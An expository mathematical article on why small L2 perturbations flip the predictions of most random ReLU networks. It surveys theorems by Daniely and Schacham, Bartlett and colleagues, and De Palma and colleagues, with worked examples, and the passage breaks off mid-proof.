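# Why small L2 perturbations change the predictions of most ReLU networks

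## What does it mean to say that a small perturbation flips most ReLU networks?

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to an ordinary one but gets a different prediction from a neural network. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, find no widely accepted explanation for them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also find no strong defence that works everywhere.

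*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that, for most untrained ReLU networks with random weights, a small step away from the input is enough to reverse the prediction. The theorem covers networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before it. Later papers relaxed that restriction, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which were designed for images. The meaning of these theorems depends on what counts as a small step and what "most" refers to.

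### The network and its gradient

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function σ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with this function, coordinate by coordinate. For an input x with d coordinates, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, write it as

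f(x) = Wₖ σ(Wₖ₋₁ σ( … σ(W₁x) … )).

Each W is a matrix of weights, and each row of a matrix belongs to one neuron. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of the network is its number of layers. The last matrix has a single row, so f(x) is a single number. The network predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative, so flipping the sign changes the prediction. The inputs at which f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. The formula omits biases, the constants that most practical networks add at each layer, and this omission matters below.

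At any input, some neurons have positive values and the rest output zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function. Setting the inactive neurons' rows to zero in the weight matrices and multiplying the matrices together gives one row of d numbers, the gradient ∇f(x). Its entries are the rates at which the output changes with each input coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The input space therefore splits into many regions, and the gradient is constant on each. If the network has no biases, f(x) equals the dot product ∇f(x)·x.

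A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At x = (3, 1) the neurons have the values 4 and 2, so f(x) = 2. The gradient there is (0, 2), so only the second coordinate affects the output near x. Decreasing that coordinate brings the output to zero at (3, 0), a distance of 1 from x, and the prediction changes just past that point.

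### Why the scale of the weights drops out

In a random network, every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and, usually, variance 1/(fan-in), where a neuron's fan-in is the number of values it receives. Training commonly starts from such weights, so Montanari and Wu (2022) note in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that the random network can be seen as the network at initialisation. The 1/(fan-in) variance keeps signals at a steady size. A neuron in the first layer receives the sum of wⱼxⱼ over all d input coordinates, and the variance of that sum is (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d, which is the mean square of the coordinates for any d.

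For a ReLU network without biases, though, any other variance would work equally well, because ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that σ(αt) = ασ(t) for every α > 0. Multiplying all the weights of a layer by 10 makes the output ten times larger at every input but never changes its sign, so the decision boundary stays where it was. Scaling a layer's weights up or down therefore doesn't change the network's robustness. In the small example, multiplying the first layer by 10 raises f(3, 1) from 2 to 20, and the nearest sign flip is still at distance 1.

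This fails when the network has biases. Subtracting 1 from the output of the small network moves the boundary near (3, 1) to (3, 0.5), half a unit away. If we then multiply the first-layer weights by 10 and leave the bias alone, the boundary moves to (3, 0.05), which is 0.95 away. It can also fail with other activation functions. Montanari and Wu give the example of a neuron that stays at zero until its input exceeds 1. If the network's inputs are small enough, every such neuron stays at zero, and changing the input slightly doesn't change the output.

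### Small compared with what?

The theorems use the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, to measure a perturbation δ. This norm, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The relative perturbation size, ‖δ‖/‖x‖, is more informative because ‖δ‖ depends on how the input x is scaled. The same photograph has pixel values from 0 to 1 in one program and from 0 to 255 in another. Distances to the boundary also depend on scale in a bias-free network. Since f(αx) = αf(x), doubling the input doubles its distance to the nearest sign flip. In the small network, the boundary is 1 away from (3, 1) and 2 away from (6, 2), so the smallest perturbation that reaches it has the same relative size in both cases.

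The theorems repeatedly give a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to constants and sometimes logarithmic factors. This is the root-mean-square size of the input's coordinates, or roughly the size of a typical pixel value for an image. A perturbation of that length could change a single pixel by about its typical value, or spread evenly over the whole image and change each pixel by only 1/√d of a typical value.

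| Input | d | √d | ‖x‖/√d as a share of ‖x‖ | Change per pixel if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey image | 784 | 28 | 3.6% | 4.6 levels |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 | 0.26% | 0.33 levels |

The last column assumes pixel values from 0 to 255 with a root mean square of 128, and for the colour image it counts each of the three colour values separately. At the larger size, the perturbation is less than one step of an 8-bit image file. These figures show only how the distance scales with d. The distance for a particular network also depends on the constants in the theorems, which multiply these figures.

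Experimenters also set budgets in relative terms. Gorton and Lewis allowed perturbations of 10% of the average input norm in toy networks with 100 inputs. This fraction equals 1/√d, where d = 100 is the number of inputs.

### How the question arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named adversarial examples in trained image classifiers. They used a numerical optimiser to search for a change of small L2 norm that would make a network misclassify an image. They made AlexNet, a network for recognising photographs, classify a set of quite different pictures as "ostrich". Some of the altered photographs looked identical to the originals. Networks with a different architecture or different training data often misclassified the same altered images.

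*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity, together with overfitting. Consider a linear function w·x. If every coordinate of x moves by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output changes by εmd, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and d is the number of coordinates. With enough coordinates, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so Goodfellow et al. expected the same method to work on them.

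"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an attack that computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image once, then takes a single step, changing each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 handwritten digits, a step with ε = 0.25 made a maxout network (a close relative of the ReLU network) misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. The success of a single straight step is evidence that the network's function does not bend very much along that step.

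Both the argument and the experiment use the max norm, the largest change in any coordinate, rather than L2. A change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has L2 length 0.25 × 28 = 7. An image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1 has length at most 28, so this change is at least a quarter of the image's length, which is not small in L2. Because a network can look fragile under one norm and robust under another, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the radius in its definition of robustness. Montanari and Wu restate the linearity hypothesis in L2, the form relevant to the random-weight theorems.

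Researchers have objected to the hypothesis as an explanation of trained networks. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), called the formal argument unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues pointed out that attacks with many small steps outperform single-step attacks, which suggests that curvature matters. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the hypothesis directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) and found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, and that moving in the adversarial direction crosses more region boundaries than moving in a random one.

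That last finding rules out a strict reading of "linear", in which the gradient stays exactly constant between the image and its adversarial version. The proofs for random networks only require that the gradient change by at most a small fraction of its own length, which can happen even while many neurons switch on and off, provided that their effects mostly cancel. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) therefore present their theorems, which cover only networks with random weights, as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis.

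### What "most" ranges over

Daniely and Schacham fix any nonzero input before drawing the network's weights at random. They prove that, for that input, the probability that a short step flips the sign of the output tends to 1 as d grows. Only the weights are random, so "most" refers to a large share of the Gaussian draws and not yet to inputs.

If almost every random network is vulnerable at any given input, then almost every network is vulnerable on most inputs. Suppose that, at every fixed input, at most 1% of random networks are resistant, meaning that no step of the permitted length flips the sign of their output. Then, for any distribution of inputs chosen independently of the weights, the share of resistant inputs is at most 1% when averaged over the networks. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, implies that at most one network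 in ten has 10% or more resistant inputs. So at least 90% of random networks are vulnerable on more than 90% of inputs. As the 1% shrinks towards zero, both 90% figures approach 100%. Daniely and Schacham use this argument to prove a corollary that holds for any such distribution, including a distribution of photographs.

Flipping a larger share of networks requires only a modestly larger perturbation. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the permitted relative perturbation size is proportional to √(log(1/p)/d), where p is the share of networks whose predictions may stay the same. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% increases this size by a factor of √2, as long as the layers are wide enough for the theorem to apply. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) state their main theorem, for smooth activation functions, with a fixed probability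 of at least 95% instead of one that tends to 1.

The proof depends on choosing the input before the weights. Someone who sees the weights first can pick inputs that have no sign flip nearby, even for a typical network. For example, if the network is a linear function f(x) = w·x and the input is x = w, the nearest point where the output is zero is the origin, so the perturbation has to be at least as long as the input. Such an input exists for every w, but when d is large, an input chosen in advance is very unlikely to resemble it.

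The theorems are about changes in a network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Bubeck and colleagues require only that ‖δ‖ be much smaller than ‖x‖ and that f(x) and f(x + δ) have different signs. The usual definition of an adversarial example, including the one in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, also compares the network's answer with a correct label. Another textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), similarly compares the classifier with a "ground truth" function. Leaving out the label makes sense for random networks, because their average accuracy on any two-class task is 50%. This is because reversing the signs in a network's last row of weights gives an equally probable network with all the opposite predictions. A sign flip in a random network is therefore as likely to correct a wrong answer as to cause an error.

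The theorems don't cover trained networks. Training moves the weights away from their Gaussian starting point, possibly to settings so rare among random draws that a result about most draws doesn't apply to them. Training also uses the data, so the weights are no longer independent of the inputs that people care about. Bartlett and colleagues suggest studying whether a network that starts from random weights stays nearly linear after training, and is vulnerable for the same reason as a random one.

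## Why is the critical distance about ‖x‖/√d?

The factor 1/√d already appears in the simplest random classifier, a linear function with random weights. The proofs for ReLU networks work by showing that, near a given input, a random network behaves almost like such a function.

### The linear case

Let f(x) = w·x, where the d entries of w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d. Let the input x have length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The output w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is then Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖x‖²/d = 1, whatever the direction of x. The squared length of w is the sum of d squared entries, each with mean 1/d, so ‖w‖ is close to 1 when d is large.

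A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, and the size of this change is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Bringing the output to zero takes a change of |w·x|, so ‖δ‖ must be at least |w·x|/‖w‖. The perturbation δ = −(w·x)w/‖w‖² has exactly this length and brings the output to zero. The minimal distance is therefore

|w·x|/‖w‖,

which is roughly the absolute value of a standard normal variable, with a median of 0.67. For a 28×28 image, d = 784 and ‖x‖ = 28, so half of all random linear functions have their decision boundary within 2.4% of the input's length, and 95% have it within 7%. For a 224×224 colour image the median falls to 0.17%.

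The square root comes from cancellation. Each term wⱼxⱼ has a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign, so the d terms mostly cancel and add up to only about √d × 1/√d = 1. With the best perturbation, the terms all have the same sign and don't cancel. Since the weights are about 1/√d, the sum from Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument is about d × ε/√d = ε√d. An ε of about 1/√d is therefore enough to offset the whole output, although the coordinates themselves have a size of about 1.

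Geometrically, the relative size of the smallest perturbation, |w·x|/(‖w‖‖x‖), is the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. For any d perpendicular axes, one of them along x, the squared cosines of the angles between w and the axes add up to 1. A random w is equally likely to point in any direction, so its mean squared cosine with x is exactly 1/d. In high dimensions, a random w is therefore nearly perpendicular to any x chosen in advance, and the boundary, the set of inputs perpendicular to w, passes close to x.

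### Why random noise does so little

A random direction is a poor choice for the same reason. Moving along a random unit vector v changes the output at the rate w·v, which is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 1/28 for the small image. Changing the output by about 1 therefore takes a step of about √d, which is as long as the input itself.

Random noise is nearly perpendicular to x, so noise of relative size r turns the input through an angle of about arctan(r). The boundary is a randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin, which separates two directions at an angle θ with probability θ/π. The noise therefore flips the prediction with probability of about arctan(r)/π. The table compares random noise with the best direction for d = 784.

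| Relative perturbation size | Random linear functions flipped by the best direction | Flipped by a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.3% |
| 2.4% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 84% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 25% |

Raising d pushes the middle column towards 100% and leaves the last column where it is.

The gap doesn't depend on the weights being random. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for any linear classifier, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) covers the cases in between, where an attacker chooses the best perturbation inside a random subspace of m dimensions. Such a subspace captures only about √(m/d) of the length of w, so the attacker needs a step √(d/m) times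 the minimal distance. If m is 1% of d, the step is ten times the minimal distance. That can still be too small to see in a photograph, so almost entirely random noise can do harm if an attacker controls a small part of it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result to curved boundaries whose radius of curvature R is at least about 5d/m times the minimal distance r (for large m). The condition is strict because an attacker confined to the subspace moves far sideways. After a sideways step of √(d/m)·r, the boundary has bent away from its tangent by about (d/m)·r²/(2R). If R is 5d/m times r, this is r/10, so the flat approximation is still roughly right.

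They then measured the ratio on trained networks: LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images of ten kinds of object), and two larger VGG networks on ImageNet photographs. For subspaces with 1% to 100% of the d dimensions, the required step averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the flat-boundary prediction, over 1,000 images per network. This is good evidence that the boundaries of these networks are fairly flat at that scale. It doesn't show whether their minimal distance is near ‖x‖/√d, because the experiment only compares one distance with another.

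A linear two-class function is sensitive to movement in only one direction, whereas a trained network can be sensitive in many perpendicular directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest boundary of CIFAR-10 networks in successive directions, each perpendicular to the previous ones. In networks with ordinary training, they found about 50 directions before the perturbations became noticeable, a small share of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

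### From linear functions to networks

Daniely and Mehalel reduce the argument for networks to three conditions. As before, ‖x‖ = √d, and a and g are positive constants that don't depend on d.

1. The output is not too large: |f(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient is not too small: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ g.
3. The gradient is stable nearby: at every point y within a distance 2a/g of x, ‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ g/3.

Suppose that f(x) is positive, and walk in a straight line in the direction opposite to ∇f(x). At the start, the output falls at a rate of at least g per unit of distance. By the third condition the rate can change by at most g/3 along the way, so the output keeps falling at a rate of at least 2g/3. Over a distance of 2a/g it falls by at least

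(2a/g) × (2g/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a. The output started at a or less, so it is now negative. A negative output works the same way with the direction reversed. The step has a constant length and the input has length √d, so the relative perturbation size is (2a/g)/√d.

The argument allows jumps in a ReLU network's gradient as long as they stay within the limit of g/3, because the output is continuous. It fails without the third condition. For example, the function max(0, t) + 0.5 has value 1 and slope 1 at t = 0.5, so linear extrapolation predicts that it reaches zero at t = −0.5. But its slope is zero for t < 0, so the output never falls below 0.5.

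The first two conditions are easy to prove, and Bartlett and colleagues derive both from a symmetry of the weights. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming weights switches it from active to inactive at x, or back, and the flipped weights are as probable as the originals. Each neuron is therefore active at x with probability one half. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient at x has the same distribution as a product of Gaussian matrices in which independent coin flips, rather than the input, determine which neurons are switched off. This product has no preferred direction in input space, so the gradient at x points in a uniformly random direction.

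This makes the connection with the linear case very close. In a network without biases f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the distance at which a linear approximation reaches zero, relative to ‖x‖, is

|f(x)|/(‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖),

the absolute cosine of the angle between x and a uniformly random direction. The linear function gave the same quantity with the same distribution. For d = 784, the median of this estimate is again 2.4%, whatever the width and depth of the network. Width and depth matter only through the third condition, which decides whether the estimate can be trusted. The proofs for different architectures differ mostly in how they establish it, and for wide layers this takes considerable work.

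The published constants are much worse than one would expect from the 2.4% figure. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, Bartlett and colleagues bound the output above by a multiple of 2^ℓ and the gradient below by 1/2^(ℓ+1), so the ratio of the two bounds grows like 4^ℓ. Much of this growth comes from bounding the output and the gradient separately. A small gradient usually comes with a small output, and their common factor cancels in the ratio of the actual values.

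### Could a shorter step be enough?

A perturbation much smaller than ‖x‖/√d usually doesn't change the sign of a random linear function. The density of the standard normal distribution is never above 0.4, so the probability that |w·x| is below t is at most about 0.8t. A perturbation of size 0.1‖x‖/√d therefore flips only about 8% of random linear functions. Daniely and Mehalel use this linear lower bound, of order ‖x‖/√d, to argue that the distance in their result is essentially the smallest possible.

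The distance varies from one function to another, and short distances are much more common than very long ones. About 1% of random linear functions on 784 inputs have their boundary at a distance of less than 0.045% of ‖x‖ from x, more than fifty times closer than the median. Only 1% have it further away than 9.2%, which is less than four times the median. An upper bound on the distance therefore needs to be only a few times the median to hold for nearly all functions, whereas a lower bound has to be far below the median to do the same.

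The three conditions also give a lower bound on the minimal distance for networks. In the ball where the gradient is stable, its norm is at most 4/3 of its norm at x, so a step must be at least 3/4 of the linear estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ to reach the boundary. By the earlier argument, a step of 3/2 of the estimate is long enough, so the minimal distance is between 3/4 and 3/2 of the estimate wherever a network satisfies the conditions. A more stable gradient narrows this range.

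The Lipschitz constant of f gives another lower bound, without relying on local linearity. This constant, written Lip(f), is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs. For a ReLU network, it equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in input space. The output can't change faster than this, so changing the sign of f(x) requires a perturbation of length at least |f(x)|/Lip(f).

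Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) bound this constant for random ReLU networks in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*. They scale the weights so that the output is typically about as large as ‖x‖, which doesn't affect the ratio |f(x)|/Lip(f) in a network without biases. With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is then about √d up to a fixed numerical factor, at almost any width and for any biases. Dividing the typical output by this constant again gives a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. For deeper networks, their upper bound on the constant contains the factor (3√2)^L, where L is the number of hidden layers. With ten hidden layers, that factor is about 1.9 million, so the resulting lower bound on the distance is too small to be of much use.

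*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor for networks without biases. If the width is at least a constant times d·L⁴·ln²(eL), the Lipschitz constant is at most a constant times √(d·ln(eL)), with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d. The factor √ln(eL) is 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for still wider networks, so their Lipschitz constant does grow with depth at this slow rate. With biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the upper bound is weaker, of order √d·(√L + √ln N) for layers of width N.

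They also show that the gradient at any single input chosen before the weights has length about √d. The steepest slope anywhere in input space is therefore larger by a factor of only √ln(eL), up to constants. So the relative distance from such an input to the boundary is usually at least of order 1/√(d·ln(eL)), which is close to the upper bounds from the flip theorems.

Conversely, a large Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a sign flip near a particular input. The network may be steep somewhere else, or its output may level off before reaching zero, as in the one-dimensional example above. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all inputs, as Geuchen and colleagues point out, while the flip theorems are about one input at a time.

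### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves a lower bound that covers many more architectures. The networks may combine fully connected layers, convolutional layers, pooling (which merges neighbouring pixels) and skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one). Their weights and biases are random Gaussians. But the theorem requires the hidden layers to be infinitely wide while the input dimension stays fixed.

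In that limit, the random network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between the outputs at each pair of inputs then describes it completely, and the separate layers no longer matter. The theorem asks two things of the process, for some constants C and M:

- the standard deviation of f(x) is at least C‖x‖;
- the standard deviation of f(x) − f(y) is at most MC‖x − y‖.

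The output must therefore be large enough at each input and must not vary too fast between inputs. De Palma and colleagues prove that their random networks meet both conditions. M is 1 for a fully connected network. For a convolutional network, M² is the number of pixels in the input divided by the number left just before the network flattens its image into a vector, so two rounds of 2×2 pooling give M = 4.

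The theorem uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. With probability at least 1 − p, there is no decision boundary within an L1 distance of

r = p√π‖x‖ / [M(12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d √(ln 2d) + 2√π)],

where ‖x‖ is still the L2 norm and d counts every colour value of every pixel. An L1 norm is at most √d times the corresponding L2 norm, so the L2 distance to the boundary is at least r/√d. Apart from the logarithms, this is ‖x‖/√d again.

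The proof bounds the maximum of a random function over a ball. At any single nearby point the output probably differs little from f(x), but an attacker can pick the best point in the whole ball. Given a positive value of f(x), the function near x equals a mean, which stays close to f(x), minus a random fluctuation. The sign flips only if the fluctuation is at least as large as the mean somewhere in the ball. Dudley's theorem bounds the expected maximum of the fluctuation using the number of small balls needed to cover the region, and the Borell–TIS inequality shows that the actual maximum seldom exceeds the expected one by much. A flip within distance r therefore requires f(x) to lie below a threshold proportional to r. But f(x) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at least C‖x‖, so it is rarely that close to zero.

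The guarantee is very loose in absolute terms. For a fully connected network with d = 784 and p = ½, it gives an L2 distance of 0.017% of ‖x‖, about 140 times smaller than the median distance for a random linear function. De Palma and colleagues note that the constants are not sharp because the general tools they use are not sharp. The theorem is informative about how the distance scales with d, but not about its actual value.

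A second part of the theorem extends the contrast with noise to deep networks. If a direction is chosen without looking at the weights, the probability of meeting a boundary within a distance of πp‖x‖/(2M + π) from x along that direction is at most p. With M = 1 and p = 10%, this distance is about 6% of ‖x‖. The formula does not contain d. The proof uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times that a Gaussian process crosses zero along a line.

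### Measured distances before and after training

De Palma and colleagues checked the scaling by attacking finite random networks. The main experiment used a small residual network (a convolutional network with skip connections) on colour images with random pixel values. For each image size, they drew 200 networks and attacked each at 10 random inputs. An attack may miss the nearest boundary point, so they ran several attacks and kept the shortest successful perturbation.

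From about 100 input dimensions upwards, the results agreed closely with the theory. The median L2 distance stayed roughly constant as d grew, while the length of the inputs grew like √d, so the relative distance fell like 1/√d. A fully connected network, a plain convolutional network and a LeNet-style network were also tested and behaved the same way. Because attacks can only overestimate the minimal distance, this experiment supports the upper bound more firmly than the lower bound, which rests on the proof.

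They next trained the residual network on two-class versions of standard image sets. On MNIST it separated odd digits from even ones with 99.4% test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it separated two arbitrary groups of five classes (airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship against the rest) with 82.5% accuracy. In both cases the median distance to the boundary stayed at the same order of magnitude.

In networks trained on MNIST, training and test images were about as far from the boundary as in random networks, but images of random pixels were closer. Training on CIFAR-10 reduced the distance for every kind of image by a factor of about three. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the uniform layout of MNIST digits makes it easier for a network to keep them away from the boundary. They also point to overfitting on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

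The distances were also distributed much as they are for a random linear function, where the probability of a boundary within a small distance t is proportional to t. The trained networks showed the same proportionality on random images, except at the largest distances. On real images it also failed at the smallest distances, because the networks classified most of these images confidently and few of them lay very close to the boundary.

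These comparisons between random and trained networks used L1 distances and covered only one small architecture and two easy tasks. The difference in L2 distance could be larger or smaller, because an attack that minimises L1 tends to concentrate its changes in a few pixels.

De Palma and colleagues give one theoretical reason to expect similar distances after training, if training is idealised as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from the distribution of random networks and keeps only those that agree with the training labels, weighted by their original probability. Suppose the true labels come from a random network of the same kind. Then a network drawn by this procedure, averaged over all the labellings that could have occurred, has the same distribution as an untrained random network, and so the same distribution of distances to the boundary. Practical networks learn by gradient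 descent instead, and the labels of real photographs don't come from a random network. De Palma and colleagues also acknowledge that the result fails for some data sets. If a data set contains nearly identical images with different labels, a network that fits them all must have a boundary between those images.

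## How was the result first proved for networks whose layers shrink?

The argument from three conditions in the previous section relies on a gradient that hardly changes near the input. The first proof, by Daniely and Schacham, allows the gradient to change direction and shows only that it never becomes short. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore keeps making progress and reaches the decision boundary after moving only a small distance. To keep the gradient from becoming short, Daniely and Schacham assume that each layer is much narrower than the one before.

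### Changing a few pixels by any amount

Daniely and Schacham were inspired by *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019), which measures a perturbation by the number of coordinates it changes, regardless of the size of each change.

Suppose a trained ReLU network classifies images by giving each of m classes a score, and an attacker wants it to classify a 7 as a 3. The attacker picks any image of a 3. As the input moves in a straight line from the 7 to this image, the m scores trace a path made of straight segments, because the network is linear on each region. The attacker then starts again from the 7 and allows only m pixels to change. Within one region, an m × m matrix links changes in these pixels to changes in the scores. If that matrix is invertible, exactly one direction of change makes the scores follow the path. The attacker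 moves in that direction until a neuron switches on or off or the path bends, then works out the new direction and continues. The final image has exactly the same scores as the 3 but differs from the original 7 in only m pixels.

The procedure can get stuck when a neuron switches, because the new matrix may reverse the changes to the pixels. Shamir and colleagues avoid this by letting one extra pixel change. They tested the method on a network with 256 hidden neurons that classified 95.7% of MNIST test digits correctly. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits, although many of their randomised runs failed to reach the target. They found no adversarial examples when they changed only 10 pixels.

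This argument doesn't work for the L2 norm, because changing the same 11 pixels a thousand times still changes only 11 pixels but can move the input a large distance. Shamir and colleagues left open whether another argument would work for L2 distances, and how to keep the pixel values within bounds.

Daniely and Schacham use a linear classifier to show that changing the prediction by altering only a few coordinates can require invalid pixel values. Let every coordinate of x lie between −1 and 1, let every weight lie between −1/√d and 1/√d, and let the output w·x be at least 1. Changing s coordinates by at most Δ each changes the output by at most sΔ/√d, so a sign flip requires Δ to be at least √d/s. With d = 784 and s = 11, at least one coordinate has to move by more than 2.5, but the valid range is only 2 wide. To stay within that range, the attacker must change at least 14 coordinates,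 or at least 194 for a 224×224 colour image.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper's main result, Theorem 3.1, is about gradient flow, the path of a point that starts at x and always moves in the direction in which the output falls fastest or, if f(x) is negative, rises fastest. Gradient descent takes separate steps in these directions and approaches the same path as the steps get smaller. Daniely and Schacham explain in their reply to the paper's NeurIPS reviewers that the length of the flow is the length of this path up to the point where the output changes sign. The path may bend, so the straight-line distance from x to the adversarial example is at most this length.

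As before, let k be the number of weight matrices. The hidden layers have widths d₁, …, d_{k−1}. The theorem assumes that

- the network is fully connected, has no biases, and keeps the same depth k as d grows;
- the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero;
- each hidden layer is a vanishing fraction of the layer before it, so that d₁/d, d₂/d₁ and so on all tend to zero;
- the last hidden layer still grows, so that d_{k−1} tends to infinity.

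Choose any nonzero input x before drawing the weights. Then, with a probability that tends to 1, gradient flow from x flips the sign of the output within a length of

C√(ln d) · ‖x‖/√d,

where C depends only on the depth. The paper's abstract leaves out the factor √(ln d). It is 2.6 for a 28×28 image and 3.5 for a 224×224 colour image.

The earlier corollary for whole distributions of inputs gives the same length but assumes that the last hidden layer grows faster than ln d.

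"A vanishing fraction" describes a sequence of ever larger networks, so no single network can meet or break the condition. When a reviewer asked what it meant in practice, Daniely and Schacham gave an example in which each layer's width is at least the square root of the previous layer's width and at most that width divided by its logarithm. With 784 inputs and natural logarithms, the first hidden layer would have between 28 and 118 neurons. If it had 100, the next layer would have between 10 and 22.

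### Matrices that can't shorten the gradient

We get the gradient by passing the last row of weights backwards through the network, multiplying it by one weight matrix at a time and deleting the entries of inactive neurons at each layer. The gradient can be very short only if this vector loses a lot of length somewhere along the way.

To rule this out, Daniely and Schacham call a matrix W *c-surjective* if, for every vector z of length at most c, there is a vector v of length at most 1 with Wv = z. This means that W maps the unit ball to a shape that contains the ball of radius c. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, 0) maps the unit ball to a filled ellipse with half-axes 1 and ½, so it is ½-surjective. Shamir and colleagues needed invertible matrices so that some change of the pixels would produce the desired change in the scores, and c-surjectivity ensures that a short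 change is enough.

The definition is about the forward direction, but it also limits how much length a vector can lose when passed backwards through W. Passing a unit vector y backwards gives yᵀW, whose length is the largest value of y·Wv over all v in the unit ball. If W is c-surjective, then Wv = cy for some such v, so the length is at least c. The converse is also true, so W is c-surjective exactly when its smallest singular value is at least c. This equivalence follows from the convexity of the ball's image, though one of the reviewers suspected it was false.

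Switching off a neuron deletes a column from the next weight matrix. In the example above, deleting the third column does no harm, but deleting the second squashes the ellipse to a line segment, which contains no ball. Daniely and Schacham therefore use a stronger property. A matrix with n columns is (α, c)-surjective if it remains c-surjective when any of its columns are deleted, as long as at least αn remain.

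The proof uses a guarantee for every set of columns, not just a typical one, because the set of active neurons may depend on W. At x itself, the earlier weight matrices alone determine which neurons feed into W, so this set is independent of W. But the path that gradient flow takes from x depends on all the weights, including W, so at a later point the active neurons could be the ones whose columns contribute least.

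### Why random matrices have this property

If the entries of W are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, its smallest singular value is usually close to 1 − √(m/n), which is about 0.64 for a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons. The matrix formed by a fifth of the columns, chosen in advance, has a smallest singular value close to √0.2 ≈ 0.45 when m is much smaller than n.

But the guarantee has to hold for every set of n/5 columns at once, and there are about e^{0.5n} such sets. The standard bound on the probability that it fails for any one set is no better than about e^{−0.1n}. Adding up this bound over all the sets gives a number far above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

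Daniely and Schacham avoid this sum by fixing a direction y first. The vector yᵀW then has n independent Gaussian entries and length close to 1. Whichever fifth of the columns is left, its entries have at least the combined length of the n/5 entries closest to zero. That length is about 0.065 when n is large, and the probability that it falls below a slightly smaller constant, c′, is exponentially small in n. This bound covers every such set of columns at once, but only for a single direction y.

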